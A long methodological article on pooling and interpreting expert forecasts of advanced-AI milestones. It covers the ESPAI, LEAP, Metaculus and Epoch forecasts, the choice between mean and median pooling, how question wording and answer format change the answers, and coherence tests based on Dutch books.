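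Surprisingly, the combined curve hardly changed when Adamczewski used a different loss function or replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones, even though the squared-error fits were extremely poor for more than 15% of the cases. This is probably because most individual fits were already acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Flexible curves are still better for reporting what individual respondents believe.

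### Averaging down the page or across it

Each person's forecast can be drawn as a curve on a chart with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side. Vertical pooling combines the probabilities that people give for the same year. Horizontal pooling combines the years in which people's curves reach the same probability. Repeating either procedure along the whole axis produces a group curve.

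Suppose three people give these answers, in years from now:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Ben | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| Cleo | 50 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

A vertical average at year 25 is the mean of the three forecasters' probabilities for that year. Ana gives 90%, Ben gives 50%, and a straight line from zero to Cleo's first point gives her 5%. The mean is 48%, so the group curve reaches 50% a few years later. A horizontal average at the 50% level is the mean of the years at which each forecaster reaches 50%. Those years are 10, 25 and 1,000, so the mean is 345. If Cleo changes 1,000 years to a million, the horizontal mean rises to about 333,000 years, while the vertical mean at year 25 stays at 48%.

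The vertical mean is stable because a probability can't go below zero or above one. In a group of a thousand, one person can move it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Years have no upper limit, and the actual ESPAI answers show what happens to their mean:

| Chance of the milestone | HLMI, mean answer | HLMI, median answer | FAOL, mean answer | FAOL, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 years | 5 years | 508,000 years | 40 years |
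| 50% | 1,310 years | 20 years | 784,000 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 457,000 years | 50 years | 1,010,000 years | 100 years |

Some respondents who gave enormous answers probably meant "never" but could enter only numbers. The enormous answers come from a few respondents, but they pull the means far above what most respondents said. For FAOL, 85% of respondents gave at least a 50% chance of it happening within 200 years.

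The logarithmic pool, the best default for single events in the previous section, also has problems here. For most years, many of the fitted ESPAI curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values, and many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves. A single 0% makes the pooled forecast 0% regardless of the other forecasts, and a single 100% makes it 100%. If the group contains both, the result is undefined. Rounding also introduces a bias, because computers can store 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1.

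An analyst can avoid the collapse by winsorizing, which means replacing extreme values with less extreme ones, but then the choice of limit largely determines the answer. If Cleo's curve were effectively zero at year 25, the logarithmic pool of the three people would be 50% with a floor of 10%, 31% with a floor of 1%, and 17% with a floor of 0.1%. On the real HLMI and FAOL data, Adamczewski found that the vertical mean roughly matches a logarithmic pool that limits probabilities to between 10% and 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since the survey asked half its respondents for their 10% and 90% years.

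### Why the median works in both directions

The median avoids both problems, and it gives the same curve whether it is taken vertically or horizontally. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not written down a proof. The proof is short for an odd number of people whose curves rise continuously. For any year and probability, say 2050 and 30%, the median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half the group gives 2050 at least 30%. Those are the same people whose curves reach 30% by 2050, so the median year for reaching 30% is 2050 or earlier in exactly the same cases.

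With an even number of people, the usual median averages the two middle values, so vertical and horizontal pooling can give different results. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and another is sure of 2050. Vertical pooling gives a 50% chance that it will have arrived by any given year between those dates. Horizontal pooling gives certain arrival in 2040, which both forecasters rule out. In a large survey the two middle curves usually lie close together, so the difference is negligible.

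In the two-person example, which average makes sense depends on why the forecasters disagree. The vertical mean keeps both of their dates as possibilities, which is reasonable if they hold rival theories and one of them is right. Averaging the years makes sense if both are measuring the same thing with some error, like two people guessing the length of a table. Disagreements about AI dates look more like the first case, since people differ over whether current methods can reach the milestone at all.

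The choice therefore affects the width of the group curve as well as its middle. The variance of a vertical mean is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their mean dates. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other each made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across the panel's questions. If the same split held for a question about dates, a curve that reflected only the typical person's uncertainty would have a standard deviation about 29% smaller than the vertical mean's. A planner who read that curve as the full range of expert opinion would be too confident.

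### What the choices did to the 2023 survey

Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses flexible curves and the median. It also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, because he considers the two questions to describe nearly the same event. More people answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to make both count equally. The table compares his result with that of the earlier method, which used gamma curves, squared error and vertical means.

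| Analysis of the 2023 ESPAI | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The survey's own paper gave 2116 as the FAOL median, slightly later than the figure here.

The year 2843 is an artefact of averaging probabilities when a minority of respondents give FAOL practically no chance for centuries. If that minority is a fifth of respondents, the vertical mean can't rise much above 80% in that time, even if everyone else is certain. The FAOL answers come close to this pattern, with one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100% for both 2080 and 2100. By 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but the low probabilities from the rest keep the mean far below the median.

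The median has the opposite weakness, because it gives less weight to the minority who expect the milestone soon and, later on, to the minority who expect it very late or never. On every milestone for which Adamczewski compared the two rules, the median curve started below the mean curve and later crossed above it. His combined curve takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL under the earlier method. Combining two sets of answers that disagree widely therefore produced a narrower curve than either set had on its own, but that narrowness comes from the median and isn't evidence of how much anyone knows.

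Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low", although the choice has a large effect on the numbers. He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether one pools the probabilities for a given year or the years for a given probability. He is much more confident about showing the spread of opinion next to the group curve. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, when the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%, and 80% in 2103, when they ranged from 25% to 100%. He also recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as these, instead of one central year.

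The vertical mean is more useful than the median for anyone preparing for early arrival, because it reflects the views of the minority who expect the milestone soon. The median better describes a typical respondent.

The 2024 round's dates, 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, are both earlier than in 2023. Portfolio gives an HLMI date of 2061 for the first round, in 2016, and 2059 for the second, in 2022. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. The largest drop came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and its rivals were spreading. The survey team sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. The sampling could therefore shift the date too, and no pooling rule can correct for people who didn't answer.

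### "Never" and dates that carry a condition

A survey can avoid million-year answers by asking whether the event will happen and then, if so, when. LEAP did this for AGI in the spring of 2026. Experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The opening section combined these answers into a chance of about 40% by 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median year of 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

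If q is the chance that the event happens before the cut-off and G(t) is the conditional curve, the unconditional curve is

F(t) = q × G(t)

For the superforecasters, this gives a 40% chance by 2047. The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional curve reaches 50%/q, here 62.5%. For the experts, that year is in the late 2050s. If q were below 50%, there would be no median before the cut-off. The remaining 20% of the probability covers both "never" and "after 2100", which are quite different predictions.

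Multiplying two medians gives only an approximate answer, and two hypothetical panels of three people show how far off it can be. In each row, the first figure is the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and the second is the chance that it arrives by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100.

| | Panel A | By 2050, unconditionally | Panel B | By 2050, unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 100%, then 30% | 30% | 100%, then 50% | 50% |
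| Person 2 | 80%, then 50% | 40% | 80%, then 90% | 72% |
| Person 3 | 30%, then 90% | 27% | 30%, then 30% | 9% |
| Median | 80%, then 50% | 30% | 80%, then 50% | 50% |

Both panels would publish the same two medians, 80% and 50%, but the median person's chance of AGI by 2050 is 30% in Panel A and 50% in Panel B. Panel A's pattern is plausible, because someone who thinks AGI will come either from current methods or not at all this century will give a low chance overall and an early date if it happens. An organiser who has the individual answers should multiply each person's two numbers before pooling.

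The order also matters for the conditional date. In Panel A, the plain mean of the three conditional probabilities is 57%. But the third person gives AGI only a 30% chance, so their view should carry less weight when we condition on AGI arriving. The unconditional forecasts average 32.3% and the chances of arrival average 70%, and dividing the first by the second gives 46%. Weighting the conditional answers equally therefore overstates the chance of early arrival by about ten points here.

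### Weighting models and people

The calculations so far give every forecaster equal weight. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a combined forecast for transformative or general AI using weights supplied by eight of its staff. The example is useful because Epoch used different rules to pool explicit models and personal judgments, and explained why.

| Model | Method | Average weight | Chance by 2050 |
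|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Estimates the computing power needed from brains and evolution, and when it becomes affordable | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | Treats past AI research as a series of failed trials | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Uses the historical frequency of shifts to faster economic growth | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insights | Extrapolates the pace of major AI discoveries | 0.03 | 8% |
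| Whole brain emulation | Estimates when a computer could simulate a human brain | 0.03 | 25% |

Each weight in this table is an estimate of the chance that the model's assumptions and method are essentially accurate, rescaled so the five weights sum to one. Epoch used a linear pool, for the same reason as in the previous section's example of two models with competing assumptions. The pooled model forecast gave a probability of 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089.

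Multiplying the weights by the table's probabilities gives 29% for 2050 instead of 27%. The difference probably comes from the gamma curves that Epoch fitted to each model's published figures before combining them.

The rescaling implicitly assumes that exactly one of the five models is right, but all five could be wrong, or several could be partly right. The brain emulation model also doesn't forecast AI in general, and Epoch suggests reading it as an upper bound on the date in case other approaches fail or are very slow.

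The average weights also hide how much the staff disagreed. One person weighted biological anchors at 0.83 and another at 0.14. Applied to the same table, the first person's weights imply a 41% chance by 2050 and the second person's imply 16%. Epoch warned that the combined model dates were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the pooling rule.

Each weight on a personal or group judgment represented the chance that the source was well calibrated on the question. Samotsvety received 0.40, Metaculus 0.23, the researcher Ajeya Cotra 0.17, the writer Holden Karnofsky 0.12 and the 2022 ESPAI 0.08. Epoch combined them with a weighted logarithmic pool because each forecast was supposed to take all the evidence into account. The result was 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100, with a median of 2045. The logarithmic pool avoided the trouble it had with ESPAI because there were only five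 sources and no probabilities near zero. A linear pool with the same weights would also have given 57% by 2050.

The two medians are 44 years apart, mostly because the semi-informative and phase-transition models leave a large chance of arrival centuries from now. Epoch thought the forecasters were probably relying more on recent progress and research trends than on long-run historical averages. But the five judgments were not independent, because Cotra had also written the biological anchors report and based her personal forecast on an updated version of that model. Weighting forecasts by calibration doesn't correct for such overlap, so one line of reasoning can count several times.

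### Where the dates stood in late 2026

The most recent group forecasts mostly give earlier dates than the large surveys. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project gives an earlier date, 2027.

In February 2026, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, with nearly 2,000 responses, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The 2030 date in the opening table comes from another reading of Metaculus that year, so a forecast labelled "Metaculus, 2026" also needs the month and the exact question.

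Some of the gap between the large surveys and the small teams may come from timing. ESPAI's respondents answered almost two years before the news of Sentinel's change, and LEAP's panelists about six months before it. Timing can't explain the whole gap, though, because the date Metaculus forecast in February was much earlier than the one LEAP forecast in the spring.

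## Questions that sound alike but ask different things

Every pooling rule assumes all the forecasters answered the same question. Suppose one person gives a 70% chance that AI will pass a medical licensing exam by 2030, and another gives a 30% chance that AI will replace family doctors by then. They may agree about both events, but averaging their answers produces 50%, which isn't anyone's probability for either event. The mistake is obvious here, but questions about advanced AI often look much more alike. Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap between the large surveys and the small teams.

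### Every task and every occupation

The best-documented case comes from ESPAI, where AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

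The table shows the year in which each combined curve reached 50%. The first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. For HLMI in the 2022 round, Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060.

| ESPAI round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

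Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 28 years later. A journalist could have used the same survey to report that researchers' expectations had barely changed or that researchers had become far more sceptical.

The gap is odd because FAOL should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. FAOL could come earlier, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

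The gap already appears in the raw answers, so neither curve fitting nor averaging creates it. In 2023, the median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it 2%. The median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, the same as the median chance of HLMI within ten years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey team assigned question variants at random, so the two questions did not go to different kinds of people.

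Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they offer several candidates. It may be a pure framing effect, in which people react differently to two descriptions of one event. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the argument above assumes. The other two candidates are differences in the questionnaire:

- Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".
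- People who got the FAOL question had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go.

The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap. In the original analysis of the 2023 answers, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while FAOL had only a 20% chance by 2051. If FAOL arrives with HLMI, its chance should be at least 50% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. For that product to be as low as 20%, respondents would have to think a major disruption at least 60% likely by mid-century.

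The earlier questions about occupations are a more plausible cause. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably have that job in mind when estimating when all jobs will be automated, while someone asked about "every task" may picture a typical task. AI Impacts could test this by asking the HLMI group to first name the task they expect to be automated last, and then give a date.

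Adamczewski, whose reanalysis merged the two questions and got 2073, argues for a single figure partly because of how people use the survey. He looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) had already described its headline date as biased because it left out the FAOL answers.

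The case against merging is that the combined date may not describe anyone's opinion. If a change of wording moves the answer by 69 years, researchers may have no settled view for a survey to measure. Adamczewski accepts that this interpretation is reasonable, but argues in AI Impacts' reanalysis that anyone who refuses to combine wordings should also refuse to combine the survey's two answer formats, which the original analysts always combined. He has "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement.

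Merging the two dates stops people from picking the one they prefer. But averaging removes the effect of wording only if there are many wordings with unrelated biases, and here there are only two, even though thousands of people answered. A third wording could move the merged date by decades. It therefore seems better to publish both dates, with the merged one as an optional summary.

The label "HLMI" can also mislead, because an older survey used it for an easier milestone. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), counted a machine as HLMI if it could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040. A plot of "expert forecasts of HLMI" over time would show the date moving from 2040 to 2061 between that survey and the first ESPAI, but the second survey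 also set a much higher bar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly applies the older, easier definition to the 69-year gap in ESPAI.

### Giving a year or giving a probability

People also give different answers to the same question when the format changes. Half of ESPAI's respondents were given probabilities and named years (the fixed-probabilities format), while the other half were given years and named probabilities (the fixed-years format). Someone with a definite probability curve in mind would describe the same curve in either format.

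The fixed-years format produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. For HLMI in 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance within 17 years (by 2040) among respondents who named years, and within 34 years (by 2057) among those who named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and would have changed if the team had split respondents between the formats differently.

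The effect also appears for a single occupation. When asked in the fixed-years format about machines replacing retail salespeople, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. Among respondents asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

One possible cause is that respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years on the page may take those as the sensible range and spread moderate probabilities across it, a guide that respondents who have to fill in the years don't get. This is only a guess, and it doesn't show which format better reflects what people believe.

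Changes over time within ESPAI are informative because the team kept the mix of formats the same. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, so opinion did shift. Comparisons with other surveys are less reliable. LEAP's panelists gave the year in which they expected AGI, whereas half of ESPAI's respondents used the format that gives later dates. The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

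The answer format can greatly change estimates of small probabilities. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Pooling answers from the two formats would be meaningless, and a linear pool would in effect discard the second group's answers.

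### Predicting the world or predicting the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

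But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A predicted vote share differs from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

A critic of the report showed how much the answers can differ, using the example of an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance.

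- **Chance that the panel's most common choice is "rapid".** The expert thinks this is 90% likely if progress is rapid and 20% likely if it isn't. The answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.
- **Share of the panel that chooses "rapid".** The expert expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose it if progress is rapid, and 11 if it isn't. The average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 = 19.7 panelists, or 35%.

The second answer also depends on how the organiser scores it. LEAP used squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the average, 35%. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been the more likely of the two outcomes, 11 panelists (19%). So one belief can lead to an answer of 19%, 23%, 35% or 36%.

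A more serious problem is that the published 23% can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how often forecasters expect the panel to be wrong. If the average expert had answered the question as written, with the same expectations about the panel, a vote share of 23% would imply only about a 6% chance of rapid progress. If that expert had expected the panel always to be right, it would imply a 23% chance.

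It is also unclear which question people answered. The question's full text ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The average probably mixes predicted vote shares with probabilities, and no pooling rule can separate them afterwards.

The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three descriptions. It defended asking about the panel's votes because anyone can count them, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, making a question about the scenarios themselves impossible to score objectively. Its researchers argued that the panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than any one member's. One of them added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the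 report's five main findings.

The need for a scoreable question justifies asking about votes, but not asking only about votes. An expert who predicts a 50% share for "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think the panel will vote at random whatever happens. The critic proposed asking for the plain probability first and then adding one or two scoreable questions about the panel. This would take respondents about a minute longer and let readers see how much of each forecast concerned AI rather than the panel.

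LEAP's 2026 question on AGI is an improvement because it asked for the probability of a yes-or-no event. The event is still a vote, though, in which more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists.

A separate objection was that even the slow scenario assumes too much progress. In it, AI completes about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and produces songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes. One critic put the chance of all this by 2030 well below 0.1%, and worried that calling it "slow" would lead respondents to treat it as the minimum.

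According to the reply, the slow scenario also covered any slower future, because panelists only had to choose the best match, and some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. On software, the critic's odds now look far too low. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take human experts about three hours, and 80% is a stricter standard than 50%. The concern about labels still holds, though, because the share of votes for "slow" combines panelists who expect the scenario as described with those who expect almost no progress. A fourth option for slower progress would have separated them. LEAP's economic forecasts use the same three scenarios, so the wording affects those too.

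### Different names for advanced AI

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 use several names for the arrival of very capable AI. Some use the same name but define it differently, and most include conditions that people tend to leave out when they quote the date.

| Term | What AI has to do | Conditions and test |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | Feasible, even if nobody builds it; no major disruption to science |
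| AGI (LEAP) | Beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | On sale; most panelists agree; dates assume it happens before 2100 |
| AGI (Cybernews poll) | Match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training | Each respondent judges |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Do all the coding at a leading AI company | AI research may still need people |
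| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | Be good enough that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Transformative AI | Change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Depends on adoption as well as ability |

The two definitions of AGI differ enough to produce very different forecasts. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, according to Playtech, 24.3% of researchers expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Another 22.3% thought it already existed, so 66% in total expected AGI to exist by 2031. LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, even on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The respondents were different, and the poll was small and taken five months later, so wording can't be the whole explanation. But a system can match a well-trained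 person on a wide range of tasks and still fail LEAP's test, for example by performing badly in one occupation.

A single publication can define the same forecast in two ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the LEAP results gives the 90th-percentile standard in its main text, but a footnote describes the forecast as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the top performer is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, so anyone who copies the footnote reports the panel's date for the wrong event.

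Unlike the other terms, "transformative AI" describes AI's effects rather than its abilities. Grace and colleagues note that AI might transform the economy without being general, and suggest this as one reason why published forecasts disagree. A general system could also exist without transforming the economy, because regulators keep it off the market or because it takes decades to spread. The definition of HLMI explicitly excludes adoption, so an HLMI date is weak evidence of when the economy will change.

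The superhuman AI researcher is a much narrower milestone than HLMI. It requires no robots and no ability in law or medicine, which is one reason to expect it earlier. The 2027 date from Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption matters more than it would for a distant forecast, because a slowdown of a year or two could push the milestone past 2027.

A planner can convert a conditional forecast into a range for the overall chance. Suppose the chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 is 60% if nobody slows development, and the planner thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The futures without a slowdown contribute 0.75 × 60% = 45%, and the futures with one contribute between 0% and 25%, so the overall chance is between 45% and 70%. If the planner thinks the milestone would still have a 20% chance during a slowdown, the overall chance is 50%. The "no disruption"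 condition on HLMI works the same way, but its effect is harder to estimate because ESPAI doesn't define a major disruption.

### Mapping definitions before pooling

An organiser can catch most of these problems before averaging the forecasts. The first step is to write out each question in full, including who judges the outcome, whether the AI has to exist or only be feasible, whether physical work counts, how much the AI may cost, the answer format and any conditions. Forecasts that match on all of these can go into one pool.

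For the others, the organiser asks whether one event guarantees another. If A can't happen without B also being true, A is sufficient for B and B is necessary for A. B is then at least as likely as A by any given date. The table shows how this applies to the milestones above.

| If this holds | Then this should hold too | Why the reverse can fail |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI is feasible | FAOL is feasible | Some tasks aren't part of any job |
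| HLMI is feasible | Automating all AI research is feasible | AI could master research before manual work |
| A superhuman AI researcher exists | An automated coder exists | Research needs more than coding |

Suppose a planner wants the chance that automating all AI research will be feasible by 2042. The 2024 ESPAI gave HLMI a 50% chance by then, assuming no major disruption. If the planner puts the chance of no disruption at 90%, the lower bound is 0.9 × 50% = 45%. For an upper bound, the planner needs a forecast of something that automating all AI research requires, such as automated coding. If automated coding has an 80% chance of being feasible by 2042, the answer lies between 45% and 80%.

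Many implications are only approximate. If the planner is only 90% sure that HLMI would bring automated research, the lower bound falls to about 40%. The bounds also combine the views of different people. One person's probabilities must respect the bounds to be consistent, but a panel that expects slow progress can reject ESPAI's HLMI figure without contradicting itself. Applying one source's bound to another source therefore assumes that the first source's forecast is reasonable. This is risky, because even ESPAI's own FAOL figures fall below the lower bound that its HLMI figures imply.

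For some pairs of questions, neither forecast puts a useful bound on the other. AGI as LEAP defines it can fail one task in ten, and those tasks might be the ones that keep human researchers necessary. A superhuman AI researcher might be unable to do a lawyer's job, although it could speed up the work of building a system that can. That speedup is a forecast about cause and effect, so a planner who relies on it should give it its own probability. AGI and transformative AI are also logically independent, as are a predicted vote share and the probability of the event that the vote is about. Such forecasts belong in separate rows with their own definitions, even if the planner then has no single date to use.

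## Testing whether a set of forecasts is consistent

A set of forecasts is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, and this can be tested before the forecasts can be scored. For example, nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2040 yet, but a forecaster who thinks AGI is more likely by 2035 than by 2040 has made a mistake. The table lists the main rules, each with a set of forecasts that breaks it.

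| Rule | Formula | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that AI research is automated by 2030, 45% that it isn't |
| Scenarios that exclude each other | P(A) + P(B) + … ≤ 1, or exactly 1 if one of them must happen | Slow progress 40%, moderate 45%, rapid 25% |
| Later deadline | P(by 2035) ≤ P(by 2040) | AGI: 35% by 2035, 30% by 2040 |
| Stronger milestone | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A guarantees B | Automating all AI research 50%, automating its coding 40% |
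| Two events together | max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | US licensing law for AI 70%, EU one 60%, both 20% |
| Conditional forecast | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) | Chip shortage 50%, slowdown given a shortage 60%, both 10% |
| Both branches | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | AGI by 2035: 40% overall, 70% if computing power keeps growing, 45% if it doesn't |
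| Future forecasts | P(A) today = the average of one's possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances | 40% today, and certain to say either 45% or 60% next year |

The lower bound in the fifth row is the least obvious. Probabilities of 70% and 60% add up to 130%, so the probability that both events happen must be at least 30%. The upper bound matters when reading detailed stories about the future, because adding an event to a story can never make it more likely. A quick check for the "both branches" rule, which needs no arithmetic, is that the overall probability must lie between the two conditional ones.

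### The sure-loss argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the classic argument for these rules in the 1920s and 1930s by treating a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a 35% chance should consider 35 cents a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 35% chance and automated AI research by 2030 a 30% chance. AGI here means a system that can do every non-physical job, including AI research, so AGI by 2030 guarantees automated AI research by 2030. A bettor sells the forecaster an AGI ticket for 35 cents and buys a research ticket from the forecaster for 30 cents. The table shows what the forecaster gains or loses.

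| By 2030 | AGI ticket, bought | Research ticket, sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −35 cents | +30 cents | −5 cents |
| Automated research only | −35 cents | −70 cents | −105 cents |
| Both | +65 cents | −70 cents | −5 cents |

Each trade was fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, but together the trades guarantee that the forecaster loses at least 5 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti called probabilities that permit one incoherent. Any set of probabilities that breaks the basic rules permits a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the probabilities obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

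People can sometimes place these bets for real. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes how a trader can profit when the prices in a prediction market on who will win a state election are inconsistent with those in another market on the winning margin.

Most forecasters never bet, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers the objections this raises. A forecaster can refuse the trades, or meet a bettor who takes the wrong side of each one and hands the forecaster a sure profit. The argument is therefore more useful for exposing a contradiction than for warning about lost money. The contradiction here is that the forecaster above values a ticket on AGI more highly than a ticket that pays in all the same cases and some others.

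Another objection is that following the rules fully would require knowing every logical truth, since each should get a probability of 100%. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may reasonably be less than certain of it. AI forecasters face a milder version of this problem when one milestone implies another but their definitions run to several pages. A forecaster who breaks the rules in such a case may simply have missed the connection.

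### Measuring the size of a violation

A bettor who could buy unlimited tickets would make unlimited money from even a tiny violation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore cap the total stake at $1 and measure incoherence by the profit that a bettor can guarantee:

incoherence = max over bets b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(oᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, oᵢ is 1 in outcomes where the event happens and 0 in the others, and bᵢ is the number of tickets bought (negative if sold). A computer can find the best bets by linear programming. In the AGI example, the bettor trades half a ticket of each kind and guarantees a profit of at least 2.5 cents.

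Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, measured by the largest change to any one of them. The smallest change that would make the pair coherent is to move both the 35% and the 30% to 32.5%.

The measure also detects violations that don't show up in any pair of events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three companies a 50% chance of automating its AI research by 2030, and gives each pair of companies a 10% chance of both doing so. Every pair passes the two-event test, which allows any joint probability from 0% to 50%. But the chance that at least one company succeeds must be at least the sum of the three single chances minus the sum of the three joint ones, which here is an impossible 150% − 30% = 120%. If each forecast is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, a bettor who sells the forecaster the three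 single tickets and buys the three joint ones collects $1.20 and never owes more than $1 net. The smallest repair changes each of the six forecasts by 3.3 percentage points.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different cap: the bettor trades in a market where each purchase pushes the price up. For an event with probability p whose opposite has probability q, the guaranteed profit is

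−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Forecasts of 50% that an event will happen and 60% that it won't have an inconsistency score of 0.010. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057, because a ten-point gap near 0% or 100% is a much larger difference in odds than one near 50%. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing if it scores 0.01 or more.

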